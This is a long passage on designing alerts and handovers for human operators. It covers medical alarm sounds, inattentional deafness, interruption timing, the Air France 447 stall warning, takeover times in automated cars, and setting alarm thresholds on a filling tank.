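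### Alarm sounds in hospitals

A nurse can judge from an alarm's urgency how fast to move, but not which patient to go to or what is wrong, so hospital alarms also have to be easy to locate and tell apart. The International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard, IEC 60601-1-8, covers alarms on almost all electrical medical equipment and defines their priorities by degree of urgency (IEC, 2020). Under CENELEC's *EN 60601-1-8:2007/A2:2021* (2021), the European version of the standard's latest amendment, manufacturers use risk analysis to rate each alarm as high, medium or low priority.

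The standard used to assign a five-note melody to each of eight categories, such as oxygenation, ventilation and temperature. All eight melodies had the same rhythm, and in practice they usually had the same key and timbre. Edworthy (2023), in *Making It Easier to Listen to Clinical Alarms*, says that nobody tested the melodies on listeners before the standards committees adopted them. They were hard to learn, especially for people without musical experience, and listeners could not tell them apart when two sounded together.

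The committees asked Edworthy to lead the design of replacements. Her team tested several kinds of sound, including auditory icons, which are usually real-world sounds used as metaphors for what they represent. A heartbeat, for example, can signal a cardiovascular alarm. Participants heard each of eight sounds once and then tried to name them over ten rounds. They got at least 80 percent of the icons right after that single hearing, but were still struggling with the old melodies after ten rounds.

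The icons were also easier to locate, because they contain a wider range of frequencies. In another experiment, listeners sat in a ring of eight loudspeakers and had to say which one an icon had come from. They were right 90 percent of the time when they had nothing else to do, and 75 percent of the time when they were also doing arithmetic in simulated intensive-care noise. People who heard the old melodies were right about 75 percent of the time in silence with no other task. The icon for general alarms was audible even in noise four times as loud, so designers who use richer sounds can rely less on volume.

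Anaesthetists and nurses then learned four of the alarms and took part in a simulation of patient care. Those who heard the icons identified the alarms faster and more accurately than those who heard the old melodies, and reported less frustration. The IEC published the amendment with the new sounds in July 2020. Edworthy was evaluating sounds her own team had designed, and the old melodies were easy to improve on, but the results are consistent across several kinds of test. The icons have to sound different, since listeners find similar ones much harder to distinguish.

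### Alarms that people do not hear

An operator who is busy enough can miss even a loud and distinctive alarm. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, which occurs when a person with normal hearing does not notice an audible sound because their attention is elsewhere.

Dehais and colleagues (2014), in *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, had 28 general aviation pilots make two landings in a flight simulator, with an alarm sounding during both. One landing also involved windshear, a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, so it was clearly audible. In the landing with windshear, 11 of them (39 percent) neither reported the alarm nor reacted appropriately, though a few of the 11 may have heard it and put it aside while they dealt with the wind.

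Experience seemed to help. Only three of the 11 had flown the landing without windshear first, so the alarm first sounded for the other eight while they were struggling with the wind. Dehais and colleagues suggest training pilots on such cases. But the second landing came soon after the first, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last until an emergency a year later.

People also miss alarms that they know are coming, so surprise doesn't fully explain missed alarms. In *The role of cognitive and perceptual loads in inattentional deafness*, 20 people guided aircraft in a simplified air traffic control simulation and had to report alarm tones while ignoring other tones. They failed to report 29 percent of the alarms. *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness* describes pilots missing audible alarms in a real aeroplane when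 their workload was high.

It is less clear which kinds of work make people miss alarms. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone when their main task made light demands on perception, but only seven did when it made heavy demands. Murphy and colleagues did not find this effect in any of four experiments with listening tasks. A driver searching a crowded screen may therefore be more likely to miss an alarm than one listening to a podcast, but the evidence is too mixed to rank activities by risk.

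One possible remedy is to change the alarm's sound. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (2026) reports that "rough" alarms, which sound harsh and fluctuate rapidly, reduce inattentional deafness under high workload. But harshness is a drawback if it makes pilots silence the alarm. Another remedy is to put a message where the operator is already looking, which is one reason to show windshear warnings on the main flight display as well as announcing them aloud.

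### Choosing the moment to interrupt

An alert is also easier to handle when it comes at a convenient moment. In 2002, McFarlane compared four ways for a computer to interrupt someone who is busy with a task. With immediate interruption, the person has to respond straight away. With negotiated interruption, the computer signals that something needs attention and the person decides when to turn to it. With mediated interruption, software estimates when the person can best be disturbed, and with scheduled interruption, messages arrive at fixed times. No method was best on every measure. People generally did well when they could negotiate, but they might then put off the interrupting task. With immediate interruption, they started that task promptly but made more mistakes in the main one.

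Suppose the car's map shows that it will have to hand over at a motorway exit ten kilometres away. At 30 metres a second, the driver has more than five minutes, so the car can announce the exit and let the driver finish the page. But for the closed lane 240 metres ahead, the driver has to start braking within six seconds, and any wait for a better moment uses up part of that time. If a driver needs three seconds to respond, the car can wait less than three, and it can't rule out in advance that this driver will need five. The car should therefore make the request immediately.

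Cockpits use something like all four methods. A warning is an immediate interruption. A caution also needs immediate notice, but the crew has some choice about when to act, so it is partly negotiated. The FAA advises placing advisories where pilots look periodically, which in effect schedules them around the pilots' own routine. Alerting systems can also mediate by holding back an alert during a phase of flight, for example when the distraction could itself be a hazard. The FAA expects manufacturers to document that such delays do not harm safety.

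The FAA advises playing one alert sound at a time and normally letting it finish. But if waiting would keep the crew from responding to a more urgent alert in time, that alert has to interrupt. The system may repeat the interrupted alert afterwards if its cause is still present.

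## Helping the operator understand and decide

The driver with the book has heard the takeover request and looked up. They have just under six seconds left to start braking, but they don't yet know what to do.

To regain situation awareness, the driver has to work out what the car was doing, what has changed, how long is left and which actions are still possible. For example, the driver may need to find out whether the car was holding its lane or overtaking, and whether there is a gap beside a nearby lorry. Someone steering by hand would already know most of this. An alert can supply some of it, but reading or listening to the alert also takes time, so its designer has to choose what to include.

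### Four kinds of content

An alert can be a bare signal. It can also give the cause of the problem, point to the hazard or recommend an action.

| Content | Example | What the driver still has to work out | What can happen if the content is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare signal | A tone | What is wrong, where it is and what to do | The driver looks up for nothing |
| Cause | "Lane closed" | Where the closure is and what to do | The driver looks for the wrong thing |
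| Location | A red outline around the cones, on the windscreen | Why the cones matter and what to do | The driver overlooks a hazard elsewhere |
| Action | "Brake" | Whether braking is safe | The driver brakes hard for no reason, with a lorry close behind |

A recommended action can save the most time, because the driver can start on it before understanding the situation. It is also the hardest kind of help for the machine to give. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on 40 harbour scenes from a camera on a small boat. Each scene contained a hazard that a system has to interpret as well as detect, such as a fire, a warning sign or the flag that marks divers in the water. The model had to describe the hazard and then choose one of up to 15 numbered paths or tell the boat to stay where it was.

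The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, took 16 seconds to choose an action, and human raters considered its choice acceptable in 27 of the 40 scenes (68 percent). Staying put would have been acceptable in 18 of the 40. The top score for descriptions was 0.87 out of 1, but another AI model awarded those scores and gave partial credit, so the two results are not on the same scale. Christensen and colleagues also found that a model could describe a hazard correctly and still choose a poor path. Newer models may do better at both tasks.

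An operator who always follows advice will be right as often as the advice is. Following advice that is right 68 percent of the time therefore hurts an operator who would otherwise choose well 90 percent of the time, but helps one who has no time to think and would choose well only half the time. Recommended actions make most sense in emergencies that leave only seconds, provided that the designer has good evidence that the advice is right. When the operator has minutes, an alert that gives the cause of the problem is often more useful, because the operator can check the cause and may think of an action that the system did not evaluate.

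### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were in the cockpit when ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The speed displays were wrong for 29 to 61 seconds, depending on the display. The crew needed to keep the aeroplane steady and follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and within a minute the aeroplane had climbed too high for its speed and was close to stalling.

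A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The crew never carried out a recovery, and the aeroplane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

The crew received many alerts, but none identified the cause. The flight computers had detected a sudden drop in several measured speeds, yet the cockpit's message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds" and began reading the messages, but they did not lead him to the right procedure. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

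Meanwhile an altitude alert, a repeated chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the main stall warning. One pilot pressed a lit button, possibly to stop the noise. The unlit button right next to it would have silenced the alert.

The stall warning was a synthetic voice saying "stall" and a cricket sound. The aircraft's safety case assumed that a crew would react within a few seconds. The warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and none of the pilots mentioned it. They may not have picked it out over the chord, or they may have distrusted it because it had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected and then stopped. No light or symbol specifically confirmed it. The co-pilot flying may also have believed that the aeroplane was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds into the warning, he said "I have the impression we have speed" and pulled the engines back to idle.

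The pilots' displays also showed a recommended action, and it was wrong. The flight director is a set of green bars in the middle of the main display, which pilots steer to match so that they follow a path the system has calculated. The bars had disappeared when the speed data became unreliable, and later came back by themselves. By the time the stall warning started, the system was in a mode for climbing at 1,400 feet a minute, so following the bars meant raising the nose. The BEA thinks the bars probably influenced the co-pilot, though investigators had to reconstruct their positions because the flight recorder did not store them.

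Then the stall warning stopped, although the aeroplane was still stalled. The warning depends on the measured angle of attack, which the computers treated as invalid whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. The rule may have looked harmless because an airliner that slow is normally on the ground, but the measured airspeed also fell below 60 knots in the stall. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Anyone relying on the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the stall.

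This reversal probably did not decide the outcome. Before it began, the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds without a response from the crew, and every valid reading of the angle of attack for the rest of the flight was 35 degrees or more. The BEA thinks it was doubtless too late to recover by then, but it says the warning's repeated stopping and starting made it harder for the captain, who had just returned, to work out what was happening.

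The crash had other causes besides the alerts. The co-pilots had not practised hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The surprise disrupted their teamwork, and the captain had left for his rest without formally naming the less experienced co-pilot as his relief. Crews in earlier incidents had also failed to apply the airspeed procedure, but the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities had not recognised this as a risk. They did know that the probes could ice up, and Air France had fitted replacement probes to the first of its aeroplanes two days before the crash.

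The legal dispute over responsibility continues. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of manslaughter in May 2026. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

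The clearest lesson for designers is that silence should not have two meanings. A stall warning has to distinguish between a stall, no stall and a measurement that can't be trusted, but on this aeroplane the warning was silent in both of the last two cases. If the measurement fails while a warning is active, the system could continue the warning until a valid reading shows that the stall is over, or replace it with an alert about the failed measurement. With the first option, a broken sensor might leave the warning sounding through an otherwise safe landing, so the crew would need a way to silence it. Designers can also simulate the correct response to an emergency and check that the alert doesn't get worse as the operator carries it out.

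The BEA recommended that the European regulator review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. It also asked the regulator to consider a visual signal to go with the stall warning, and a dedicated alert for faults such as blocked probes. It wanted the flight director either to disappear during a stall warning or to show suitable instructions.

### Pointing to a hazard the car cannot identify

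The Airbus's computers had detected the speed problem, so an alert could have given the cause. A car's software may detect only that something unfamiliar is in the road. It then can't display a cause, but it can still show where the object is.

In *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025) propose guiding the driver's eyes to a hazard. A camera inside the car tracks the driver's gaze, while software identifies other parts of the scene that affect how the driver should respond. The system then plans a route for the eyes from where the driver is looking, through those places, to the hazard. A head-up display marks the route with arrows or icons, which can pulse or change colour as the hazard becomes more urgent, and sounds reinforce them.

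The detour is meant to prevent target fixation, in which a driver stares at one object, misses other dangers and may even steer towards it. But it also takes time. If each extra stop holds the gaze for a third of a second, a car at motorway speed travels 20 metres during two stops. The driver with the book isn't looking at the windscreen, so a sound or vibration would have to come before the arrows.

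Shleibik and colleagues had not built a prototype of their concept or tested it on drivers, and they assume that another system has already detected the hazard. Making the arrows more conspicuous may not help, because Einhäuser and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, report that highly conspicuous alert signals can lengthen reaction times.

### Taking over a boat from the shore

Christensen and colleagues also tried an alert, an automatic manoeuvre and a human takeover on a real boat. Five people recruited from inside the organisation each did one run, playing the captain of a fleet of autonomous ferries from a control station on shore. None had driven a boat remotely, and three had never driven one at all.

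The boat approached a buoy carrying a diver's flag, and the experimenters triggered an alert by hand. An AI model took about 30 seconds to choose an evasive manoeuvre. Once the boat had started the manoeuvre, the participant came to the station, which showed camera views, a map and the model's explanation. The participant had to work out what was happening, take control with a joystick and steer to the nearest dock.

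All five participants managed the situation safely, but several could not tell whether the boat was already acting or only suggesting an action. Those who concentrated on the camera view often missed the hazard's position and the time since its detection, which were shown on the map. They asked for these details to appear in the camera view.

They also found the AI's text too long. In one run, it took about 50 words to explain what the model had detected, why it mattered and what to do, and it repeated the instruction to keep clear of the buoy in several forms. At four words a second, that takes about 12 seconds to read. Some participants coped by ignoring the text and relying on the pictures.

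Participants in the experiment wanted a shorter text, but none was tested, so the results don't show that it would have helped them take over faster or more safely. The participants also expected an anomaly and supervised only one boat. Christensen and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by Veitch and colleagues (2024) in which people performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and when they had no decision support. Whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over. Help with understanding may therefore matter more in the busy control rooms that such systems are meant for than it did in this trial.

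### Giving notice before the decision is due

A fifty-word alert would be less of a problem if the operator could read it before having to decide anything. An advance notice makes this possible by letting the operator get ready first and take over later.

Suppose the car passes a sign for roadworks a kilometre before the closed lane. It can't yet tell whether its own lane is affected, but it can announce "Roadworks in one kilometre. You may need to take over." The driver has 33 seconds to put the book down, look at the road and notice the lorry. If the takeover request then comes at 240 metres, the driver already understands most of the situation and may have a plan. If no request comes, the driver has lost half a minute of reading. Because a needless notice does so little harm, the car can give one on much weaker evidence than it needs for a takeover request, though too many would teach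 the driver to ignore them.

The notice should include a time or place and something to look for. A vague request to stay alert just gives the driver another vigilance task, and the failure of Mackworth's danger-zone briefing suggests that such requests don't work.

Gomaa and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning of a takeover while they typed or did a visual search task. The researchers recommend longer warnings when there is no hazard and the surroundings are complex, and shorter ones when there is a hazard and the surroundings are simple. It makes sense that extra time helps more when there is more to take in. However, the researchers varied the timing of the takeover request, so their results do not show how much a separate notice before the request would help.

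### Showing how confident the system is

A car could also display its confidence all the time, for example with a bar that shrinks as conditions get harder. A driver who saw the bar shrinking in heavy rain could stop reading before the car requested anything. But the bar helps only a driver who looks at it. To alert one who keeps reading, the car would also have to make a sound when the bar gets low, which would make the display another advance notice.

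The display also has to make clear what the confidence refers to. Suppose it reads 95 percent, meaning the car has a 95 percent chance of getting through the next minute without help. If each minute is independent, the chance of getting through a half-hour journey without help is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. A driver who thinks the 95 percent refers to the whole journey will be badly unprepared.

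Air France 447's flight director unintentionally worked as a confidence display. Its bars disappeared when the system lacked usable data, so their return implied that they were valid again, as the BEA points out. The system did have the data it needed to calculate an instruction, but confidence in that data did not justify confidence in the instruction, which was unsuitable for an aeroplane about to stall.

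The graded alarms in Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's simulated chemical plant showed confidence more simply, giving the likelihood of a fault only when an alarm went off. They helped modestly, but the students could not check the containers themselves. A driver who sees the bar shrinking can look at the road, so the information may be more useful in a car.

### Rewriting a takeover request

Suppose the car announces the closed lane with this message: "Automated driving system limitation detected. Please be prepared to resume control of the vehicle." At a normal speaking rate of 150 words a minute, these 14 words take 5.6 seconds. The car travels 168 metres in that time, and the driver has to start braking within 176 metres. The driver can't tell from "limitation" what to look for, and may take "be prepared" to mean that the takeover will come later.

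A better version would be a short tone followed by "Take over and brake. Lane closed ahead." The alert takes 2.8 seconds, and the driver has heard the instruction after 1.6 seconds.

"Take over" makes it clear who has to drive, which was one source of confusion in the boat trial. "And brake" gives the driver something to do immediately. "Brake" on its own would be quicker, but a driver might think the car was describing its own action. "Lane closed" gives the cause, so the driver can check the advice against the scene and knows the obstacle won't move. "Ahead" tells the driver where to look, and a red outline around the cones on the windscreen could do this more precisely.

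The message omits the distance because the car travels 30 metres every second, so a spoken figure would be out of date almost at once. A shrinking bar beside the outline could show how much time is left.

The wording should also depend on what the car has detected. If another vehicle is close behind, telling the driver to brake hard may be bad advice, whereas "Take over. Lane closed ahead." leaves the choice to the driver. If the software can't identify what is blocking the lane, "obstacle ahead" is more accurate than a guess. The message should stop once the driver has taken over, and the display should confirm who is in control. If spray then hides the cones from the camera, the outline should change to a symbol showing that the camera can't see them. If the outline just disappeared, the driver could think the lane was clear.

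## How long people take to respond

The driver with the book has just under six seconds, and whether that is enough depends on how quickly people take over. Researchers have measured takeover times under hundreds of experimental conditions, nearly always in driving simulators. The automated car is therefore the best-measured case of a person responding to an alert.

### What counts as taking over

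The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the time from the start of the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang and colleagues point out that some researchers count manual driving from the first visible sign that the driver is getting ready, such as putting a hand on the wheel, while others count it from the first conscious steering or braking. The second interpretation matches the general definition of operator response time, which runs from the start of an alert to the first deliberate corrective action.

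A driver who grabs the wheel may turn it slightly without meaning to, so researchers need a rule for telling deliberate inputs from accidental ones. The usual rule comes from *Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), which counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had reached 10 percent of its travel. Below those thresholds, steering only stabilised the car and braking hardly slowed it. Other researchers count any input, or set a threshold for how sharply the wheel accelerates. Small differences in response times between experiments may therefore come from the use of different rules.

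The starting point of a response time can also be unclear. Zhang and colleagues excluded an experiment in which the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, because the drivers might have responded to either one.

Takeover time, however it is measured, does not include the rest of the manoeuvre or the time the driver needs to get the car under steady control.

### The average, and what changes it

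The 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined had 4,556 participants and reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the takeover request was a 60-second countdown, so drivers had little reason to hurry. One of the shortest, 0.87 seconds, came from an experiment in which drivers only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared. Much of the range therefore comes from differences between the tasks.

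Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages to separate the effects of different factors. Their reference case is a driver in a Level 3 car who is doing a visual task with their hands free when an audible request to take over comes. A collision is at most eight seconds away, and no other road users affect the choice of action. The table shows what the model predicts when one factor changes.

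| Situation | Estimated average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Reference case | 2.15 |
| The driver is holding a device | 2.71 |
| The driver has to consider other road users | 2.58 |
| The driver has no visual task | 1.95 |
| The request has no sound | 2.66 |
| The request also vibrates | 1.80 |
| Medium urgency (for example, 8 to 15 seconds to a collision) | 2.75 |
| Low urgency (15 seconds or more, or no foreseeable collision) | 3.43 |
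| Level 2 car | 1.62 |

The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, so the effects multiply. Holding an electronic device multiplies the time by 1.26, and having to consider other road users multiplies it by 1.20. The driver with the book has a lorry in the next lane and, as with a device, has to put the book down first. Applying both multipliers gives 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20, or about 3.25 seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the controls than to perceive and process the request. They recommend against letting drivers hold anything for such tasks if a takeover could be urgent, and suggest a mounted display instead.

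Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect because only one thing changes. Holding a device added 1.33 seconds on average to response times, more than twice the model's estimate. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. People responded 1.41 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. Each comparison drew on five or fewer studies.

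Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. Because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition, many of the recorded times must come from people who had recently taken over. Somebody whose real car has driven itself without incident for months has had no such practice and will probably be slower than the averages.

Age had no consistent effect on response times, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. This is surprising because older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may make up for this by taking over promptly when they don't strictly need to, or by getting less absorbed in other tasks. The effect of age may also depend on what the driver is doing. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, younger drivers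 who were reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond, and older drivers took 4.33 seconds.

### People take longer when they have longer

In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers with a longer time budget took 1.35 seconds longer to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this using research on ordinary braking, which distinguishes how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before touching the controls.

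Drivers do not always take longer to respond when they have more time. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds to take over and took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average. In another, by Huang and Pitts, drivers given 4 or 7 seconds took almost the same time on average (1.75 and 1.79 seconds). But the general tendency to take longer when given more time is strong enough that a takeover time measured in an emergency is a poor guide to how soon drivers will act when there is no emergency.

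Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. They had noticed that most experiments were about emergencies, although planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, would be more frequent. They had 26 drivers in a simulator read a newspaper or monitor the automation, then asked them to take over. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were slower and varied more when they had something else to do. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, report a difference between unhurried and hurried takeovers of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds at the median, depending on what the driver was doing.

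A driver who takes 25 seconds to respond at a motorway exit may be acting sensibly, and wouldn't necessarily take as long to respond to a barrier. However, drivers can hurry only if the request makes clear that there is a reason to. If the request for the closed lane sounds just like the one for the exit, some drivers will probably assume it can wait.

### The slowest drivers

The slowest drivers matter more for safety than the average driver, because most of those who crash will be drivers who take much longer than average to respond. Takeover times are right-skewed, with a long tail of slow drivers. Across 397 of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the standard deviation rose with the mean (correlation 0.82). Situations that slow the average driver therefore tend to delay the slowest drivers even more.

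Several experiments with average takeover times of around 3.25 seconds had standard deviations between about 1.0 and 1.8 seconds. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data. By a rough calculation, between 2 and 8 percent of drivers in the example of the driver with the book would then start braking too late to stop before the closed lane, even though the average driver would have more than two and a half seconds to spare.

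The real share is probably higher. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published averages leave out participants who never responded. Studies also can't record a takeover time of eight seconds if the car hits an obstacle after five.

The experiments also provide little evidence about drivers who are asleep. In the few studies that tested drivers with their eyes closed, they took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task. But closing one's eyes in a simulator is very different from falling asleep after two hours on the motorway. Zhang and colleagues cite sleeping drivers as an example of the extreme delays that may cause accidents, and say their analysis can't show how likely a crash is or which time budget would be safe.

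### What happens after the first movement

A driver can respond quickly and still take over badly. Gold and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in a simulated automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they needed to take over. After about 15 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane, and a tone and a symbol signaled them to take over. Half of the participants were then five seconds from the accident, and the other half were seven seconds from it.

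The drivers given five seconds made their first deliberate input after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds made theirs after 2.89. The drivers given seven seconds therefore used about 0.8 of their two extra seconds before acting and had about 1.2 more for the manoeuvre.

The five-second group did better on takeover time, but its members braked more often, even though they could have steered into the empty middle lane. Three of the 15 members whose data the researchers analysed either stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. Failing to check had no consequences because the experimenters had kept the middle lane clear, but on a real motorway some of these quick responses could have ended in a crash.

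Gold and colleagues compared both groups with people who had driven the same route by hand and came upon the accident without warning. They used the car's acceleration to measure how harshly each driver braked and steered. With five seconds to go, it averaged 6.8 metres per second squared for the drivers taking over, close to an emergency stop, and 2.9 for those already driving. With seven seconds, the averages were 5.7 and 1.8. The difference between drivers taking over and those already driving was large and statistically significant, although the hand-driving groups had only five and eight usable members. The difference between the five-second and seven-second groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that drivers who have been looking away brake and steer harshly when they take over than that two more seconds make them smoother.

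Most studies nevertheless concentrate on speed. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies. All of them reported takeover times, but nine reported how close the car came to a collision, measured in seconds, and only eight reported how many drivers crashed. This focus on speed could lead designers to reject useful alerts. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that requests that indicate the hazard's direction did not shorten takeover times, but pointed out that such requests might still help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

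Measuring the quality of a takeover is harder, because improving one result can worsen another. A driver who brakes abruptly may stay further from the obstacle, but jolts the occupants and leaves the car behind less room. Liang and colleagues found 38 measures of takeover quality and no generally accepted standard.

People take far longer to regain steady control than to make their first input. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied 37 drivers on a simulated motorway at about 70 miles an hour. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in another. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds and then overcorrected for another 10 to 15. Their steering and lane position settled down after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time the car had gone more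 than a kilometre. When the automation switched off because drivers had looked away, their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds.

"Settled down" here means that the measurements stopped changing. Merat and colleagues did not compare them with the same people's steering during ordinary driving. Drivers can avoid a hazard in far less than 40 seconds, as the participants in Gold's experiment did when they got around an accident. But they may still be steering unevenly and looking in the wrong places if another hazard appears soon afterwards.

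### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used real cars. Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less need to hurry than they would on a road. But they also know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen.

The type of simulator may also affect response times. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments that used basic simulators and gave drivers nothing else to do. Because these features occurred together, we can't tell from this finding how much the simulator itself contributed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the simulator's effect separately and found no significant difference between basic and sophisticated simulators.

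*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared unhurried takeovers by 26 people in a simulator with takeovers by 12 people in a Tesla on English motorways. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road, where the slowest takeover took 15.41 seconds. The simulator times ranged from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, so these are apparently the same 26 people Eriksson and Stanton tested.

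People may have responded faster because they were on a real road, but the two settings also differed in other ways. Participants in the simulator had to press a button on a touch screen to take over, whereas those in the Tesla could brake or steer. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training for insurance purposes, had used driver assistance before and had a safety driver beside them. In both settings the car made a request of some kind every 30 to 45 seconds, so no request can have been very surprising.

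Eriksson and colleagues found a strong correlation between the simulator and road times and concluded that simulators are valid for comparing conditions, even if the times themselves differ. This conclusion seems too strong, because they sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and any two sets with a similar shape will correlate strongly once sorted. The correlation shows that both sets have a long tail of slow takeovers, but not that a change which slows drivers in the simulator would also slow them on the road.

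A much larger set of road data comes from companies testing self-driving cars. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) covers 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, according to Liang and colleagues. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. Eriksson and colleagues quote Google's figure for its own test drivers, which was 0.84 seconds over 272 events.

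Liang and colleagues contrast the test drivers' 1.14 seconds with the average of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, and conclude that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. But the drivers were also doing different jobs. A test driver has to monitor the car constantly and be able to take over immediately, as the Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?* (2019) explains. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, a Level 2 driver with no visual task, an audible request and an imminent collision takes about 1.5 seconds, which is much closer to the test drivers' time. The test drivers' times therefore don't show how quickly someone reading a book would take over.

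Some of the road times may also measure something other than a response to a takeover request. California requires companies that test automated cars to report every disengagement, when the car leaves automated mode. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that in the reports for 2022 and 2023, the human driver started an average of 86 percent of disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution. A driver who does this isn't answering a takeover request, so there is no takeover time as the ISO standard defines it. If the earlier reports had a similar mix, many of their reaction times must have been measured from some other event, such as the driver noticing a problem.

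The newer reports are less useful for measuring response times. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains that only early versions had to state how long the driver took. The road figures from California and the Tesla experiment both come from people whose job was to keep watching, so they don't measure how long a driver who is free to read would take. Simulators are still the better guide to that, despite their faults.

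### When the operator has to find the fault

Drivers can respond in a few seconds partly because braking is often a reasonable first move. Pilots and control-room staff may have no such default action, since the right response can depend on what has gone wrong.

On Air France 447, one co-pilot was moving the controls well before the stall warning began, so measuring response time up to the first input would have shown a prompt response to the original fault. But his input was wrong, and the crew never carried out a recovery in the roughly four minutes they had.

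The several minutes Bainbridge allows for shutting down a plant by hand are a judgement rather than a measurement, and a single air crash can't show how long pilots usually take. But both suggest that an operator who has to diagnose a fault may need minutes, even if acknowledging the alert takes only seconds.

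## Setting the alert early enough

Once designers know how long operators take to respond, they can work out when an alert has to sound by counting back from the time when the harm would occur. They subtract the time the remedy needs to take effect, the response time of a slow operator, and a margin for error.

### An alarm on a filling tank

Suppose a valve sticks open in a chemical plant and the level in a tank rises by 2 percentage points a minute. The tank overflows at 100 percent. The operator can stop the flow by closing a second valve, but this takes two minutes, so they have to send the command by the time the level reaches 96 percent. A slow operator might need eight minutes to notice the alarm, find out why the level is rising and send the command. A two-minute margin brings the total to ten minutes, during which the level rises 20 points, so the alarm should sound at 76 percent.

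A designer who thinks of the alarm as a sign that the tank is nearly full would probably set it at 95 percent. The alarm would then sound two and a half minutes before the tank overflowed. The valve needs two minutes, so the operator would have only 30 seconds to respond. With a slow operator, the tank would overflow for seven and a half minutes before the flow stopped.

The 76 percent setting is right for only one rate of rise. If the level rises by 4 points a minute, the same alarm leaves the operator four minutes. The designer could plan for the faster rise and move the alarm to 52 percent, but if the tank normally stands at 60 percent, the alarm would sound continuously during normal operation.

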